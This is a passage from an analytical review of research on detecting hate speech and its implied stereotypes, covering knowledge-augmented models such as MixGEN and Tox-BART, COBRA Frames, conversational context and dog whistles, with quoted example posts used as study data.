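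This is reasonable evidence that ToKen learned more than the quirks of its training posts, although SBIC also draws on Reddit and extremist sites. It doesn't show that the added facts helped, because every ToKen model in the comparison had both the subtasks and the extra knowledge. Separating their effects would require a model that had only the subtasks.

### Writing the implied stereotype first

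In another experiment, AlKhamissi and colleagues added one more subtask, in which the model had to write the stereotype that the post implied, or "None" if the post wasn't hate speech, before giving the label. F1 fell at every training size, by between 1.2 and 5.4 points, although working out the implication might be expected to make the label easier. With 64 posts, F1 dropped from 70.93 to 65.50, which was still above the label-only model's 57.60.

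AlKhamissi and colleagues blame the implied statements in SBIC, which they describe as noisy and sometimes too generic, and they think a much larger model would make better use of them. The design of the experiment probably contributed too. They defined hate speech by offensiveness and target alone, so once a model had answered those two questions correctly, writing the stereotype could only introduce mistakes. A model that wrote a stock stereotype for a harmless post would tend to label the post hateful, because in training a stereotype always came before a "yes".

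Putting the label first avoids this problem. In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained models to give the label, then the target group and implied statement. With the largest Flan-T5 model they tested, F1 on SBIC rose slightly, from 82.8 to 83.7. Replacing the human-written statements with step-by-step explanations from GPT-3.5 raised F1 to 86.2. Yang and colleagues think the human-written statements help so little because they skip the reasoning that connects them to the post.

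The order of the subtasks mattered even without the implied statement. When AlKhamissi and colleagues moved the question about offensiveness from first place to third, after the two about the target, F1 on the development posts fell from 62.31 to 27.11 with 32 training posts. The questions and answers were the same, so background knowledge doesn't explain the 35-point drop. The 4.25-point gain from ATOMIC is hard to interpret when reordering the questions can change the score this much.

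### COMET and sarcasm

COMET should be better suited to sarcasm. A sarcastic remark often praises something that people normally dislike, and COMET predicts what people normally want and feel. It might therefore help with ironic posts such as the one about Disney, where the writer's horror doesn't fit the event.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Sarcasm Detection with Commonsense Knowledge*, give "I love to see a doctor every day" as an example of sarcasm. They added COMET's output to each text, tried two kinds of strategy for selecting the useful parts, and reported good results on two Twitter datasets and one from Reddit. Lin notes that the knowledge only supplemented the text, and that models did poorly when they used it alone.

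In *Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2021) found no benefit from adding commonsense knowledge. They used COMET to predict what the person in each text wanted and what would happen to them, then combined these predictions with the text using a small neural network.

| Dataset | Accuracy with text only | Accuracy with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 96.13% | 96.16% |
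| Tweets | 69.09% | 67.88% |
| Reddit comments | 67.95% | 67.50% |

The trained network made little use of COMET's predictions. Hiding them changed its confidence by 1.4 percentage points on average, while hiding the original text changed it by 28.

Some of COMET's predictions were useful. For "final at 7am, I'm ready", it predicted that the person wants to go to bed and has to go to work, which captures the contrast behind the joke. But for "Going to watch a movie about murder. merry christmas ;)", it predicted that the person wants to have fun and gets tired, which misses the clash between murder and Christmas. Adding the predictions also made the network misclassify some texts it had previously got right. Depending on the dataset, between 65% and 97% of those texts weren't sarcastic.

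The two studies used different datasets and combined text and knowledge differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Later tests suggest that the benefit is real but usually small. In *Just Like a Human Would*, Min, Li and colleagues (2023) reran Li and colleagues' system on four datasets and compared it with a detector that also used BERT but relied on a list of emotional words instead of COMET. Li and colleagues' system scored 4.4 points higher in macro F1 on one dataset and was within a point of the other detector on the remaining three.

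Min and colleagues' own system adds two COMET predictions to each text, one about the likely result of an event and one about how the speaker will feel. Removing either prediction lowered macro F1 by 0.2 to 2 points. The predictions could be badly wrong. For the complaint "Oh joy another drive by with absolutely no proof or evidence", COMET predicted the result "goes to jail", apparently treating "drive by" as a shooting. The writer was more likely complaining about someone who makes an accusation and leaves.

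## MixGEN and the test with random facts

AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether ToKen needed true facts or only the practice of training on them. In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on a similar system, MixGEN. They replaced the facts most relevant to each post with random ones, and the random facts worked about as well.

### Three sources of help

Sridhar and Yang (2022), in *Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation*, built MixGEN to write a post's implied statement, a task that earlier models trained on SBIC had done poorly. MixGEN consists of several copies of BART, the language model used in ToKen, each trained on the task using one of three sources of knowledge.

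One source is the annotators' labels. Sridhar and Yang trained a BERT classifier to predict a label from SBIC, such as whether a post targets a group. The classifier has attention weights, numbers that show how much it draws on each token, and MixGEN passes these to BART:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ

Here hⱼ is BART's vector for token j, aᵢⱼ is the i-th attention weight on that token, and vᵢ is a vector learned in training. This is like giving BART a copy of the post with some words highlighted. BART never receives the labels themselves, so the method also works on unlabelled posts.

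Another source is ConceptNet. The program looks up every noun, verb and adjective in the post and ranks the triples it finds:

score = rarity of the word × weight of the triple

The rarity measure, called inverse document frequency, is high for words that few posts contain. The weight comes from ConceptNet and is higher for better-supported statements. The program turns the top 20 triples into simple sentences, such as "Car is a vehicle", and adds them to the end of the post.

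This formula can favour the wrong facts, because the more often a corpus mentions a group, the lower the program ranks facts about that group. In an invented example, "women" occurs in 3,600 of 36,000 posts and "standard" in only 36, so their rarity scores are ln(10) ≈ 2.3 and ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. For the hiring sentence, a triple saying that a standard is a kind of flag, with a weight of 1, would score 6.9. A triple about women with a weight of 2 would score only 4.6.

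The last source is GPT-2, which supplies stereotypes in four steps.

1. One copy of BART learns to name the group that a post targets.
2. The program puts the group's name into openings such as "The … were known for" or "The … have a part-time job as", and GPT-2 completes them. The best version used 15 completions per post.
3. Another copy of BART learns to write these completions when given the post.
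4. The same copy then learns to write the implied statement.

At the end, this copy takes only the post as input, but the completions have already changed the model, as the ATOMIC triples did in ToKen. The completions depend on nothing in the post except the group, so a post about women and hiring gets the same openings as a post about women and driving. They can therefore supply stereotypes about women but not the premises that connect a particular post to one of those stereotypes.

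### Merging the drafts

The full system uses six of these models, two for each source, to generate six drafts of the implied statement. A final copy of BART takes only these drafts as input, without the post, and generates the answer.

One of the milder examples is a post saying that when a male contraceptive pill finally arrives, "it should be red". (This may be a pun on the red pill in the film *The Matrix*.) The annotators wrote no implied statement. The paper shows one draft from each source:

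| Source | Draft |
|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | (blank) |
| ConceptNet triples | women are promiscuous |
| GPT-2 completions | women are promiscuous |
| **Final answer** | (blank) |

The final model followed the blank draft, although the other two sources were generally more reliable. Sridhar and Yang suggest that MixGEN has a deeper understanding of the kinds of knowledge it combines. A simpler explanation is that the final model can learn which patterns of drafts tend to go with which answers, even though it can't check the drafts against the post. In a sample of 200 posts, the model that used labels left only one draft blank when it should have written a stereotype. A blank from that model is therefore strong evidence that the annotators left the field blank too.

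### Large gains on SBIC, tiny ones on Latent Hatred

The table gives BERTScores on the test posts of both corpora.

| Model | SBIC | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0.638 | 0.909 |
| With annotators' labels | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| With 20 ConceptNet triples | 0.773 | 0.909 |
| With GPT-2 completions | 0.811 | 0.910 |
| All combined | 0.817 | 0.912 |

On SBIC, the triples raised the score by 0.135 and the full system raised it by 0.179. On Latent Hatred, the full system raised the score by 0.003 and the triples did not raise it. The labels lowered the score there, which Sridhar and Yang attribute to the dataset's lack of the toxicity labels that this method relies on.

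They attribute the generally weaker results on Latent Hatred to the dataset having only one reference statement per post, while SBIC has several. That could explain the lower scores, but not why the benefit of the added knowledge nearly disappeared.

Blank answers may be a better explanation. Many SBIC posts have no implied statement, so a model must predict when to leave the answer blank. In Latent Hatred, every post used for this task has an implied statement. BERTScore is usually high for any two short English sentences, and no model in the table scored below 0.89 on Latent Hatred. The average of 0.638 on SBIC therefore probably includes many posts that scored close to zero because either the model or the annotators had written nothing. If so, much of the gain on SBIC could come from predicting blanks more accurately, which doesn't help on Latent Hatred. The GPT-2 completions include examples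 of blank answers, since BART is trained to write nothing for any post in which the program finds no target group.

There are other reasons to doubt that the facts produced the gain on SBIC. With only 3 triples per post, the score was already 0.768, so the other 17 added just 0.005. BART alone also scored surprisingly low, below both GPT-2 (0.741) and the older GPT (0.713). Sridhar and Yang trained it for three passes through the data and the GPT models for five. They also trained each BART model only once, and if plain BART happened to have a poor run, any addition would seem to help.

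The combined system should also have been compared with six copies of plain BART, merged in the same way. Merging several models' answers often improves results even when the models all have the same knowledge, so this comparison would have shown how much of the last small gain, from 0.811 to 0.817, came from combining different kinds of knowledge.

### Errors in 200 posts

Sridhar and Yang also sorted the models' answers to 200 development posts by the type of error.

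| | GPT-2 alone | Labels | Triples | GPT-2 completions | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a stereotype where annotators wrote none | 46 | 37 | 44 | 30 | 24 |
| Wrote nothing where annotators wrote a stereotype | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong group | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Right group, wrong or vague stereotype | 37 | 41 | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| Accurate | 99 | 110 | 122 | 130 | 137 |

The full system got 15 more posts right than the model with triples. It invented 20 fewer stereotypes but made 5 more errors of other kinds. So its whole advantage came from correctly writing nothing when a post implied no stereotype, and it was slightly worse at identifying stereotypes that were present.

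The model with triples made the fewest errors on posts that did imply something, 34 compared with 55 for GPT-2 alone. This is the best evidence in the paper that ConceptNet helped. But the model with triples uses BART, and the table doesn't include plain BART, so the improvement may come from BART and not from the triples.

The researchers also recorded why the models went wrong. The model that used labels was especially prone to reacting to a single word, such as the name of a group, and ignoring the rest of the post. The full system misread sarcasm or irony in 7 posts, more than any other model, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

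This reading of 200 posts is the only check by people. Sridhar and Yang acknowledge the lack of a proper human evaluation as a limitation. They explain that the outputs are short, that earlier work also lacked such an evaluation, and that they wanted to spare annotators from harmful content. These reasons are understandable, but the main results still depend on overlap scores. *HateXScore* (2026), a later study of explanations of hate speech, concludes that traditional metrics can't reflect the quality of the reasoning.

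### A rerun in which plain BART won

Yadav and colleagues reran MixGEN with the triples and the GPT-2 completions, but without the label data, which they couldn't obtain. They used a smaller version of BART, and their results differ a great deal from the original ones. The BLEU scores below are out of 100.

| | SBIC, original | SBIC, rerun | Latent Hatred, original | Latent Hatred, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
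| BART alone | 50.5 | 72.17 | 46.0 | 38.38 |
| BART with triples | 64.5 | 68.41 | 46.3 | 47.23 |
| Effect of triples | +14.0 | −3.76 | +0.3 | +8.85 |

In the original study, triples helped a lot on SBIC and hardly at all on Latent Hatred. In the rerun, they hurt on SBIC and helped a lot on Latent Hatred.

The scores with triples are fairly similar in the two studies, but the scores of plain BART differ by 22 points on one corpus and 8 on the other. So the apparent value of the triples depended mostly on how well plain BART happened to do. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hardware or random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made in training) may explain the differences. The change in model size could also have contributed.

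The GPT-2 completions lost their advantage too. On SBIC, the model trained on them scored 72.12, level with plain BART.

Whether the triples appear to help also depends on the score used. On SBIC, they lowered BLEU and ROUGE-L but raised BERTScore from 78.05 to 80.37.

### StereoKG, a graph made of stereotypes

ConceptNet might be the wrong source, because it consists mainly of everyday facts. So Yadav and colleagues repeated their tests with StereoKG, a much smaller graph that Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) built from Reddit and Twitter. It has 4,722 entries about ten groups: Americans, Chinese, French, Germans, Indians, atheists, Christians, Hindus, Jews and Muslims.

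The method uses presupposition. Someone who asks "Why are Germans so disciplined?" assumes that they are. Deshpande and colleagues searched for questions that began "Why are …" or "Why do …" followed by a group's name, along with statements such as "… are so". They collected 11,259 examples, then used programs to turn the questions into statements, group similar ones and convert the results into triples.

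Three students rated a sample of 100 triples. Of the triples that came from several similar posts, 59.2% were coherent, complete and recognisable as a stereotype or a piece of cultural knowledge, compared with 44.0% of those from a single post. The students had heard of only 29% of the triples from several posts and 13% of those from a single post, so many entries may be one person's opinion rather than a widespread belief. But the students had German, Indian and Iranian backgrounds, and people from elsewhere might recognise more of the entries.

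StereoKG doesn't distinguish stereotypes from true statements about a culture, so, like ConceptNet, it needs a "believed by some" mark. Its coverage is uneven, with 1,071 entries about Americans and 43 about Jews. Its ten groups don't include women, so searching it for the hiring sentence could at best return stereotypes about nationalities and religions.

Deshpande and colleagues tested the graph on hate speech detection by training RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the graph's contents before training it on the task. Scores on the full test sets barely changed. They then looked only at posts containing a stereotype about one of the ten groups, but found just 9 in one collection and 33 in the other. In the first, the best version raised macro F1 from 72.5 to 73.8, well within the margin of error. In the second, the same training lowered it from 77.7 to 75.6.

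The graph did help the model fill in missing words in sentences such as "Americans don't have free [healthcare]". The right word was among its top five guesses 49% of the time, up from 37%. However, the test sentences came from StereoKG, so the model had already been trained on much the same material.

### Replacing the relevant facts

Yadav and colleagues reasoned that if relevant facts improve the implied statements, irrelevant ones should make them worse. For each post, they tried the 20 triples with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. The table gives the BLEU scores.

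| Facts added | ConceptNet, SBIC | ConceptNet, Latent Hatred | StereoKG, SBIC | StereoKG, Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.17 | 38.38 | 72.17 | 38.38 |
| Most relevant | 68.41 | 47.23 | 63.57 | 46.39 |
| Least relevant | 68.97 | 47.40 | 60.31 | 46.92 |
| Random | 69.69 | 48.34 | 60.80 | 47.27 |

The random facts did best of the three sets in three of the four pairings. The same sets came first on ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The differences are only about one point, and on Latent Hatred, where Yadav and colleagues ran significance tests, results with the most relevant facts were not reliably different from results with the other two sets. Adding any of the three sets was significantly better than adding none.

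The exception is StereoKG on SBIC, where the most relevant facts beat random ones by 2.8 points and the least relevant ones by 3.3. Even there, BART did far better without any facts. Choosing relevant facts seems to have reduced the damage from adding 20 stereotypes, most of them probably about the wrong group.

For ConceptNet, the program drew both the random triples and the least relevant ones from those it had already retrieved for the words in the post. A random triple for the hiring sentence would still be about standards, hiring or women. The ConceptNet test therefore shows that MixGEN's ranking formula doesn't help, but not that facts unrelated to the post would have worked just as well.

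StereoKG provides a stronger test because the program compared each post with every triple in the graph, using vectors that represent their meanings. The least relevant triples were therefore the ones furthest from the post. On Latent Hatred, using them still gave results no worse than using the most relevant triples.

Two annotators then rated how well the "most relevant" triples retrieved for 20 posts from each corpus could help explain the stereotype. They used a five-point scale, which presumably started at 0, since some averages are below 1. ConceptNet's triples averaged 0.3 and 0.2 on Latent Hatred. StereoKG's averaged 0.43 and 0.19 on SBIC, but 2.35 and 1.15 on Latent Hatred.

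### Does the content matter, or was the retrieval too poor to tell?

One reading of these results is that the content of the facts doesn't matter, and extra text on any subject may change how BART trains. The other is that content would matter if the program found the right facts, but it retrieved facts so poorly that its "relevant" triples were also noise.

Under either reading, knowledge can't explain the gain of about 9 points on Latent Hatred, because the least relevant facts produced it too. BART was originally trained to restore damaged text, so after training on only 5,722 posts, plain BART may still tend to copy its input. Adding 20 unrelated sentences might stop the copying. This explanation is a guess, but checking plain BART's outputs would quickly confirm it or rule it out.

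Research on other tasks offers some support for the view that the content of the added facts doesn't matter. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, also replaced matched facts with random ones, in several well-known systems and on 12 datasets, none of them about hate speech. In one task, finding names in financial text, BERT had an F1 of 86.1. Adding matched facts raised it to 87.5, random facts to 87.4, and random numbers in place of facts to 87.2. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) reports that systems for answering commonsense questions could still perform well with extensively corrupted knowledge graphs.

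But Fu and colleagues also found a case where the content of the facts mattered. They replaced the usual facts with very short ones that gave only the type of thing a name referred to, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal. When the task was to identify how two things in a sentence are related, F1 was 84.9 without facts, 87.3 with matching ones and 83.4 with random ones. In another experiment, the gap between matching and random facts generally shrank as they added more facts to each text. MixGEN adds 20, so one useful fact could easily make little difference.

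The low ratings also suggest that retrieval was the problem, at least for ConceptNet. If people see almost nothing in the triples to help explain a post, BART is unlikely to benefit from them.

The StereoKG ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that better retrieval alone wouldn't be enough for this model. If poor retrieval were the whole problem, relevance should have made the most difference where the retrieved facts were best. StereoKG's facts got much higher ratings on Latent Hatred than on SBIC, yet relevance made a difference only on SBIC. The evidence is weak because the ratings cover only 20 posts per corpus and the two annotators' averages differed by a factor of two.

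A fact that is nearly relevant may even be worse than a random one. Cuconasu and Maarek (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, studied language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Documents that ranked highly but didn't contain the answer made the models less accurate, while random documents improved accuracy by up to 35%. This could explain why random triples did slightly better here, though gaps of one point may also be due to chance.

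### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The way to separate these readings is to take retrieval out of the experiment. People would write the premises that a reader needs for each of, say, 2,000 posts, leaving out the implied statement itself. For the hiring sentence, they might write that a hiring standard is a minimum and that employers lower a minimum when too few people meet it. Researchers would then train the same model separately with each of these additions:

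- nothing
- the premises written for that post
- premises written for a different post about the same group
- premises written for a post about a different group
- meaningless text of the same length

If the right premises did no better than meaningless text, their content wouldn't affect this model's performance. If they clearly beat all the other additions, poor retrieval would explain the earlier results. The third condition tests whether a premise about women might help just by naming women. If such premises worked as well as the right ones, the model would be using the extra text to identify the group and not to infer what the post implies.

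The model needs to be trained separately for each condition, because one that has seen thousands of useless triples probably learns to ignore whatever follows the post. Giving such a model good premises only at test time would understate how much they help. Each condition would also need several training runs, because plain BART's score varied so much between the two studies. People would have to judge whether the statements were correct.

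A negative result would apply only to BART, which is small by current standards. A larger model might use premises that BART does not.

### Toxicity labels in place of facts

Yadav and colleagues concluded that the facts were of little use and proposed adding information about how toxic a post is. They tested two main versions of the resulting system, Tox-BART.

One version adds predicted labels to each post. A BERT model trained on about two million online comments scores the post for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. For each category, the program adds a token such as "threat" if the score is at least 0.5, or "not threat" if it is lower.

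The other version uses labels that people wrote for the corpus, including the name of the targeted group. These labels are much more informative, but a new post doesn't come with them, so a moderator's tool would have to predict them first.

| BLEU | SBIC | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 72.17 | 38.38 |
| With random ConceptNet triples | 69.69 | 48.34 |
| With predicted toxicity labels | 64.89 | 41.94 |
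| With annotators' labels | 69.85 | 47.72 |

The annotators' labels performed about as well as MixGEN, as Yadav and colleagues say, but also about as well as random triples. On SBIC, adding the labels gave worse results than adding nothing. It would be very odd if information about the targeted group made the implied statement harder to write, so the scores may again reflect how training went more than the information the model was given.

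Yadav and colleagues argue that BART at least responds to the content of the toxicity labels, because corrupting the predicted labels made the results on SBIC worse.

| Labels added to the post | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 64.89 | 64.52 |
| Based on random scores | 64.73 | 62.79 |
| "Yes" to all six | 62.95 | 59.72 |
| As predicted, but in ordinary words | 68.92 | 72.32 |
| As predicted, with "severely toxic" reversed | 74.64 | 83.89 |

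Making the labels random lowered BLEU by only 0.16 points and slightly raised ROUGE-L. By the standard Yadav and colleagues applied to the triples, this is poor evidence that the content of the labels matters. Writing the same labels in ordinary words, such as "not insulting", had a much larger effect than making them random.

Even more strangely, reversing only the severe-toxicity label (last row) raised BLEU by nearly 10 points, to more than plain BART's 72.17. Few posts are severely toxic, so reversing the label marks almost all of them as severely toxic, usually wrongly. Yadav and colleagues suggest that this makes the model state stereotypes more openly. It might also make the model leave fewer answers blank, which would fit the 19-point rise in BERTScore. But setting all six labels to "yes" also marks every post as severely toxic, and that lowered both scores, so the gains seem at least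 as likely to be an accident of training.

Yadav and colleagues ran a small human evaluation. Twenty volunteers compared Tox-BART's statements with GPT-3.5's for 17 SBIC posts, without knowing which system had written each statement.

| | Tox-BART | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.17 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.74 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.27 |
| Similarity to annotators' statements (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 2.78 |
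| Right group | 78% | 49% |

Tox-BART did better than GPT-3.5 on every measure, most clearly at naming the right group. GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because it had no training on SBIC and was instructed to use simple words and keep the answer short, which may have encouraged vague answers. In one SBIC joke, the question is why all women are left-handed, and the answer is that they don't have rights. GPT-3.5 gave the implied statement as "Women are not capable", while Tox-BART wrote "women don't have rights". Tox-BART's statement is closer to what the annotators wrote, but it mostly repeats the joke's words, so it takes little background knowledge to produce.

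The volunteers all worked in language processing or computational social science, and 17 posts are too few to represent SBIC. More importantly, the evaluation can't show whether the toxicity labels helped. It used the version with predicted labels, which had scored 7 BLEU points below plain BART on SBIC, and the volunteers never saw plain BART's answers.

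## COBRA Frames and dog whistles: meanings that depend on speaker and audience

The systems described so far process each post by itself and add facts about its words, names or groups. Those facts aren't enough to determine what "I'm impressed that your English is so good!" implies. When a teacher says it to a student in an English class, it implies that the student has done well, but when a white employee says it to a Black colleague in a meeting, it implies that people who aren't white don't speak English as their first language.

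### A frame with a speaker, a listener and a situation

The example comes from *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which extends Social Bias Frames. Social Bias Frames has only one field about the speaker. A COBRA frame starts with a statement and short descriptions of the speaker, the listener and the situation, then adds seven free-text fields.

| Field | Teacher to student | White employee to Black colleague |
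|---|---|---|
| Intent | to give a compliment | to give a compliment |
| Target group | none | Black people |
| Power dynamics | none | racial power differential |
| Implied statement | the listener has done well | non-white people are not native English speakers |
| Emotional reaction | happy | annoyance, anger |
| Later reaction | more confident in speaking | avoids the speaker |
| Offensiveness | harmless | microaggression |

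The intent is the same in both columns, although the implied statement differs.

Zhou and colleagues knew of no collection of statements with their settings, so they had GPT-3.5 write one.

1. They took 13,000 statements tagged as offensive from ToxiGen, a set of subtly hostile sentences written by GPT-3.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote three plausible settings for each statement, guided by examples that the researchers had prepared.
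3. GPT-3.5 then filled in the seven fields for each statement in each setting.

This produced 32,582 frames. Three crowdworkers checked a sample of 500 settings, and at least two of them judged 92% of the settings plausible. In a sample of 567 frames, at least two of three raters judged 97% of the explanations likely, and all three did so for 84%. "Likely" is a fairly easy standard to meet when the explanation is already written. Zhou and colleagues noticed that people tended to explain the implications better than GPT-3.5, which sometimes just reused the statement's words.

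### The same words, harmful and harmless

For a harder test, the researchers collected 1,000 statements from a website where people report microaggressions. For each statement, GPT-3.5 wrote one setting that made it harmful and another that made it harmless. "That's a good girl", for instance, is harmless when a parent is praising a daughter but harmful when a male boss says it to a female employee. The final test used 344 combinations of statement and setting on which all three annotators agreed, half of them harmful.

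Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Flan-T5, an open language model, on the frames and called the result CHARM. The last column below is calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful uses flagged | Harmless uses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, given the setting | 55.2% | 99.4% | 89% |
| CHARM (3 billion parameters), no setting | 50.0% | 72.3% | 72% |
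| CHARM (3 billion), given the setting | 66.5% | 98.8% | 66% |
| CHARM (11 billion), given the setting | 71.4% | 96.5% | 54% |

CHARM without the setting was bound to score 50.0%, because a model that sees only the words gives both uses of a statement the same answer and so gets one right and the other wrong. Even the best model flagged over half of the harmless uses, which is a more useful result. Its training probably contributed, since every training statement had been tagged as offensive. GPT-3.5 did even worse. It flagged "Wow! You're so articulate!!" from a professor to a student, with the explanation that the remark implied something about people of colour, although the setting didn't mention race.

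A high score on this test wouldn't prove much either. In the full set of pairs, 71% of the less offensive settings were among friends or family, compared with 8% of the more offensive ones. Labeling every statement harmless among friends or family and harmful elsewhere would therefore be right about 82% of the time, without using the statement's text.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models' explanations for 100 ordinary frames. All three raters accepted 66.5% of the explanations from a model trained and tested without settings, 70.8% from one given settings only in training, and 75.5% from one given them in both training and testing. So almost half of the gain came without information about the setting of the frame being explained, though 100 frames is too few to measure that share precisely.

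### When the context is a conversation

COBRA's descriptions specify who is talking to whom. Moderation software is more likely to have only the earlier messages in the conversation, and adding those messages as context has been much less successful in studies.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had annotators label the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw each comment alone, while another also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. A reply such as "No, I don't think so" looks harmless alone, but not as an answer to "Don't they deserve some respect too?" With context, the labels of 13 out of 250 comments (5.2%) changed, nine to toxic and four to non-toxic.

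On Twitter, context mostly had the opposite effect. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets with and without the preceding messages. The workers marked 18% as abusive without context and 10% with it. In one example, a person swears and says they are hanging up, but the previous tweet shows that they are playing along with a friend's joke about an angry phone call.

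The two studies' results are more similar than their totals suggest. Only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments were labeled toxic when shown alone. With context, 4 of those 11 were no longer labeled toxic, and only 9 of the other 239 became toxic. On Twitter, context reduced the number of tweets labeled abusive by 46%. In both studies, context removed a large share of the toxic or abusive labels. However, the Wikipedia numbers are very small, and some labels would have changed anyway because different people supplied them.

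Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether several classifiers ranked toxic comments above harmless ones. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Classifier | Comment only | With the previous comment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.5–75.9 | 73.3–74.6 |
| BERT trained on a larger set of comments | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity detector | 79.3 | 81.9 |

The gains in the lower two rows weren't statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a benefit. But the test was very unlikely to detect a modest gain, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic. That left about 30 toxic comments for each test and 90 for training.

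Menini and colleagues' BERT classifier had a macro F1 of 0.89 on single tweets and about 0.76 when it also received the preceding ones. The labels changed along with the input, so the lower score does not establish that added context reduced performance, which is how Brook and Markov cite it. The classifier with context had to predict the labels of people who had seen the context, and those labels are harder to predict from words. The correlation between swearing and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Testing whether the conversation helped would require training a classifier on the second set of labels without showing it the conversation.

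### Why people use the situation and classifiers often don't

One reason is that few comments depend on it. Suppose that 5% do, and that a classifier's accuracy on those rises from 50% to 71%, as CHARM's did. Its overall accuracy would rise by only about one point (0.05 × 21). Because these comments are rare, the classifier also has few examples to learn from, and it can predict most other labels from the words of the post alone.

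The earlier messages also leave much of the context unstated. A person reading the exchange about the phone call infers that the two people are friendly and that the swearing is part of the joke. COBRA would state the friendship as "a conversation between friends", but a classifier given the raw tweets has to infer it, and Menini and colleagues had only 800 abusive tweets to train it on. Deleted tweets also leave gaps in the conversation, so the preceding tweet isn't always the one the writer was answering.

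Conversational context can help when it supplies something specific, and Brook and Markov list three studies that found gains. Gao and Huang added usernames and article titles to comments on news stories and gained 5 F1 points. Markov and Daelemans added earlier replies and gained 6 points at identifying the target of hateful comments. Pérez and colleagues added article titles and earlier comments and gained 2 points at detecting hate speech and 6 at sorting it into finer classes. Titles and earlier comments probably help identify targets because they show whom "they" refers to.

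The meaning of the compliment about English depends on the race of the speaker and the listener, which none of this supplies. Zhou and colleagues chose not to infer the demographics of real authors, for ethical reasons. A writing assistant could ask the user who will read a draft, but a moderation system would often have to guess.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle has two meanings at once, one for the general public and one for insiders. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) use the example of "cosmopolitan". Most people think a complaint about the "cosmopolitan elite" is about worldly, well-travelled people, but some listeners understand it as an attack on Jews. These insiders recognise the speaker as one of their own and interpret the word accordingly. If anyone objects, the speaker can point to the literal meaning.

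Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly American, from research, news coverage and public wikis. Some only signal who the speaker is. With "wonder-working power", for example, a speaker signals a shared faith to evangelical Christians without insulting anyone. Other dog whistles also make a claim about a group or stand in for its name.

The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the terms meant, using 12 prompts. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some included the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". The table shows how often the answer contained the coded meaning.

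| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned many coded meanings that it gave only when the prompt pointed towards them. But a program analysing a new post gets no such hint. Every term in the test came from the glossary, so the test couldn't measure how often GPT-3 would assign a coded meaning to an innocent word.

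When asked to list dog whistles, GPT-3 produced 45% of the glossary. It named 69% of the terms used in formal politics but only 13% of those from informal online speech. Journalists and academics have written a great deal about the political terms, so GPT-3 may have learned them from explanations rather than from seeing them in use.

Perspective also performed poorly on dog whistles. When Mendelsohn and colleagues filled 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, Perspective rated the dog-whistle versions as the least toxic.

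### Finding the coded uses

Most dog whistles are also ordinary words, so a program can't use a glossary to determine which uses are coded. "Soy" usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as weak. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models and 62 crowdworkers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The table gives the accuracy of the crowdworkers and the two best models, which were given a few worked examples first.

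| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a dog whistle | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Pick it out | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The models did better than the crowdworkers, who chose from a short list of possible answers. Both did worse when they had to say what the term meant.

Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by giving GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and up to ten sentences containing it, and asking which uses were coded. They ran each query three times and kept only the consistent answers. They used this method on more than 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress to build Silent Signals, a corpus of 16,550 coded uses, which is at most about one passage in six. The true share may be higher because the method discards doubtful cases, but a filter that flagged every listed term would probably still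 be wrong most of the time.

The researchers checked 400 of the selected passages by hand and found that 85.3% used the term with its glossary meaning. Another 4.1% seemed to use it with a different coded meaning. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle about Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Most of the remaining errors came from people who mentioned the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a member of Congress warning that an anti-terrorism campaign might become a war against Islam.

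### Newer tests

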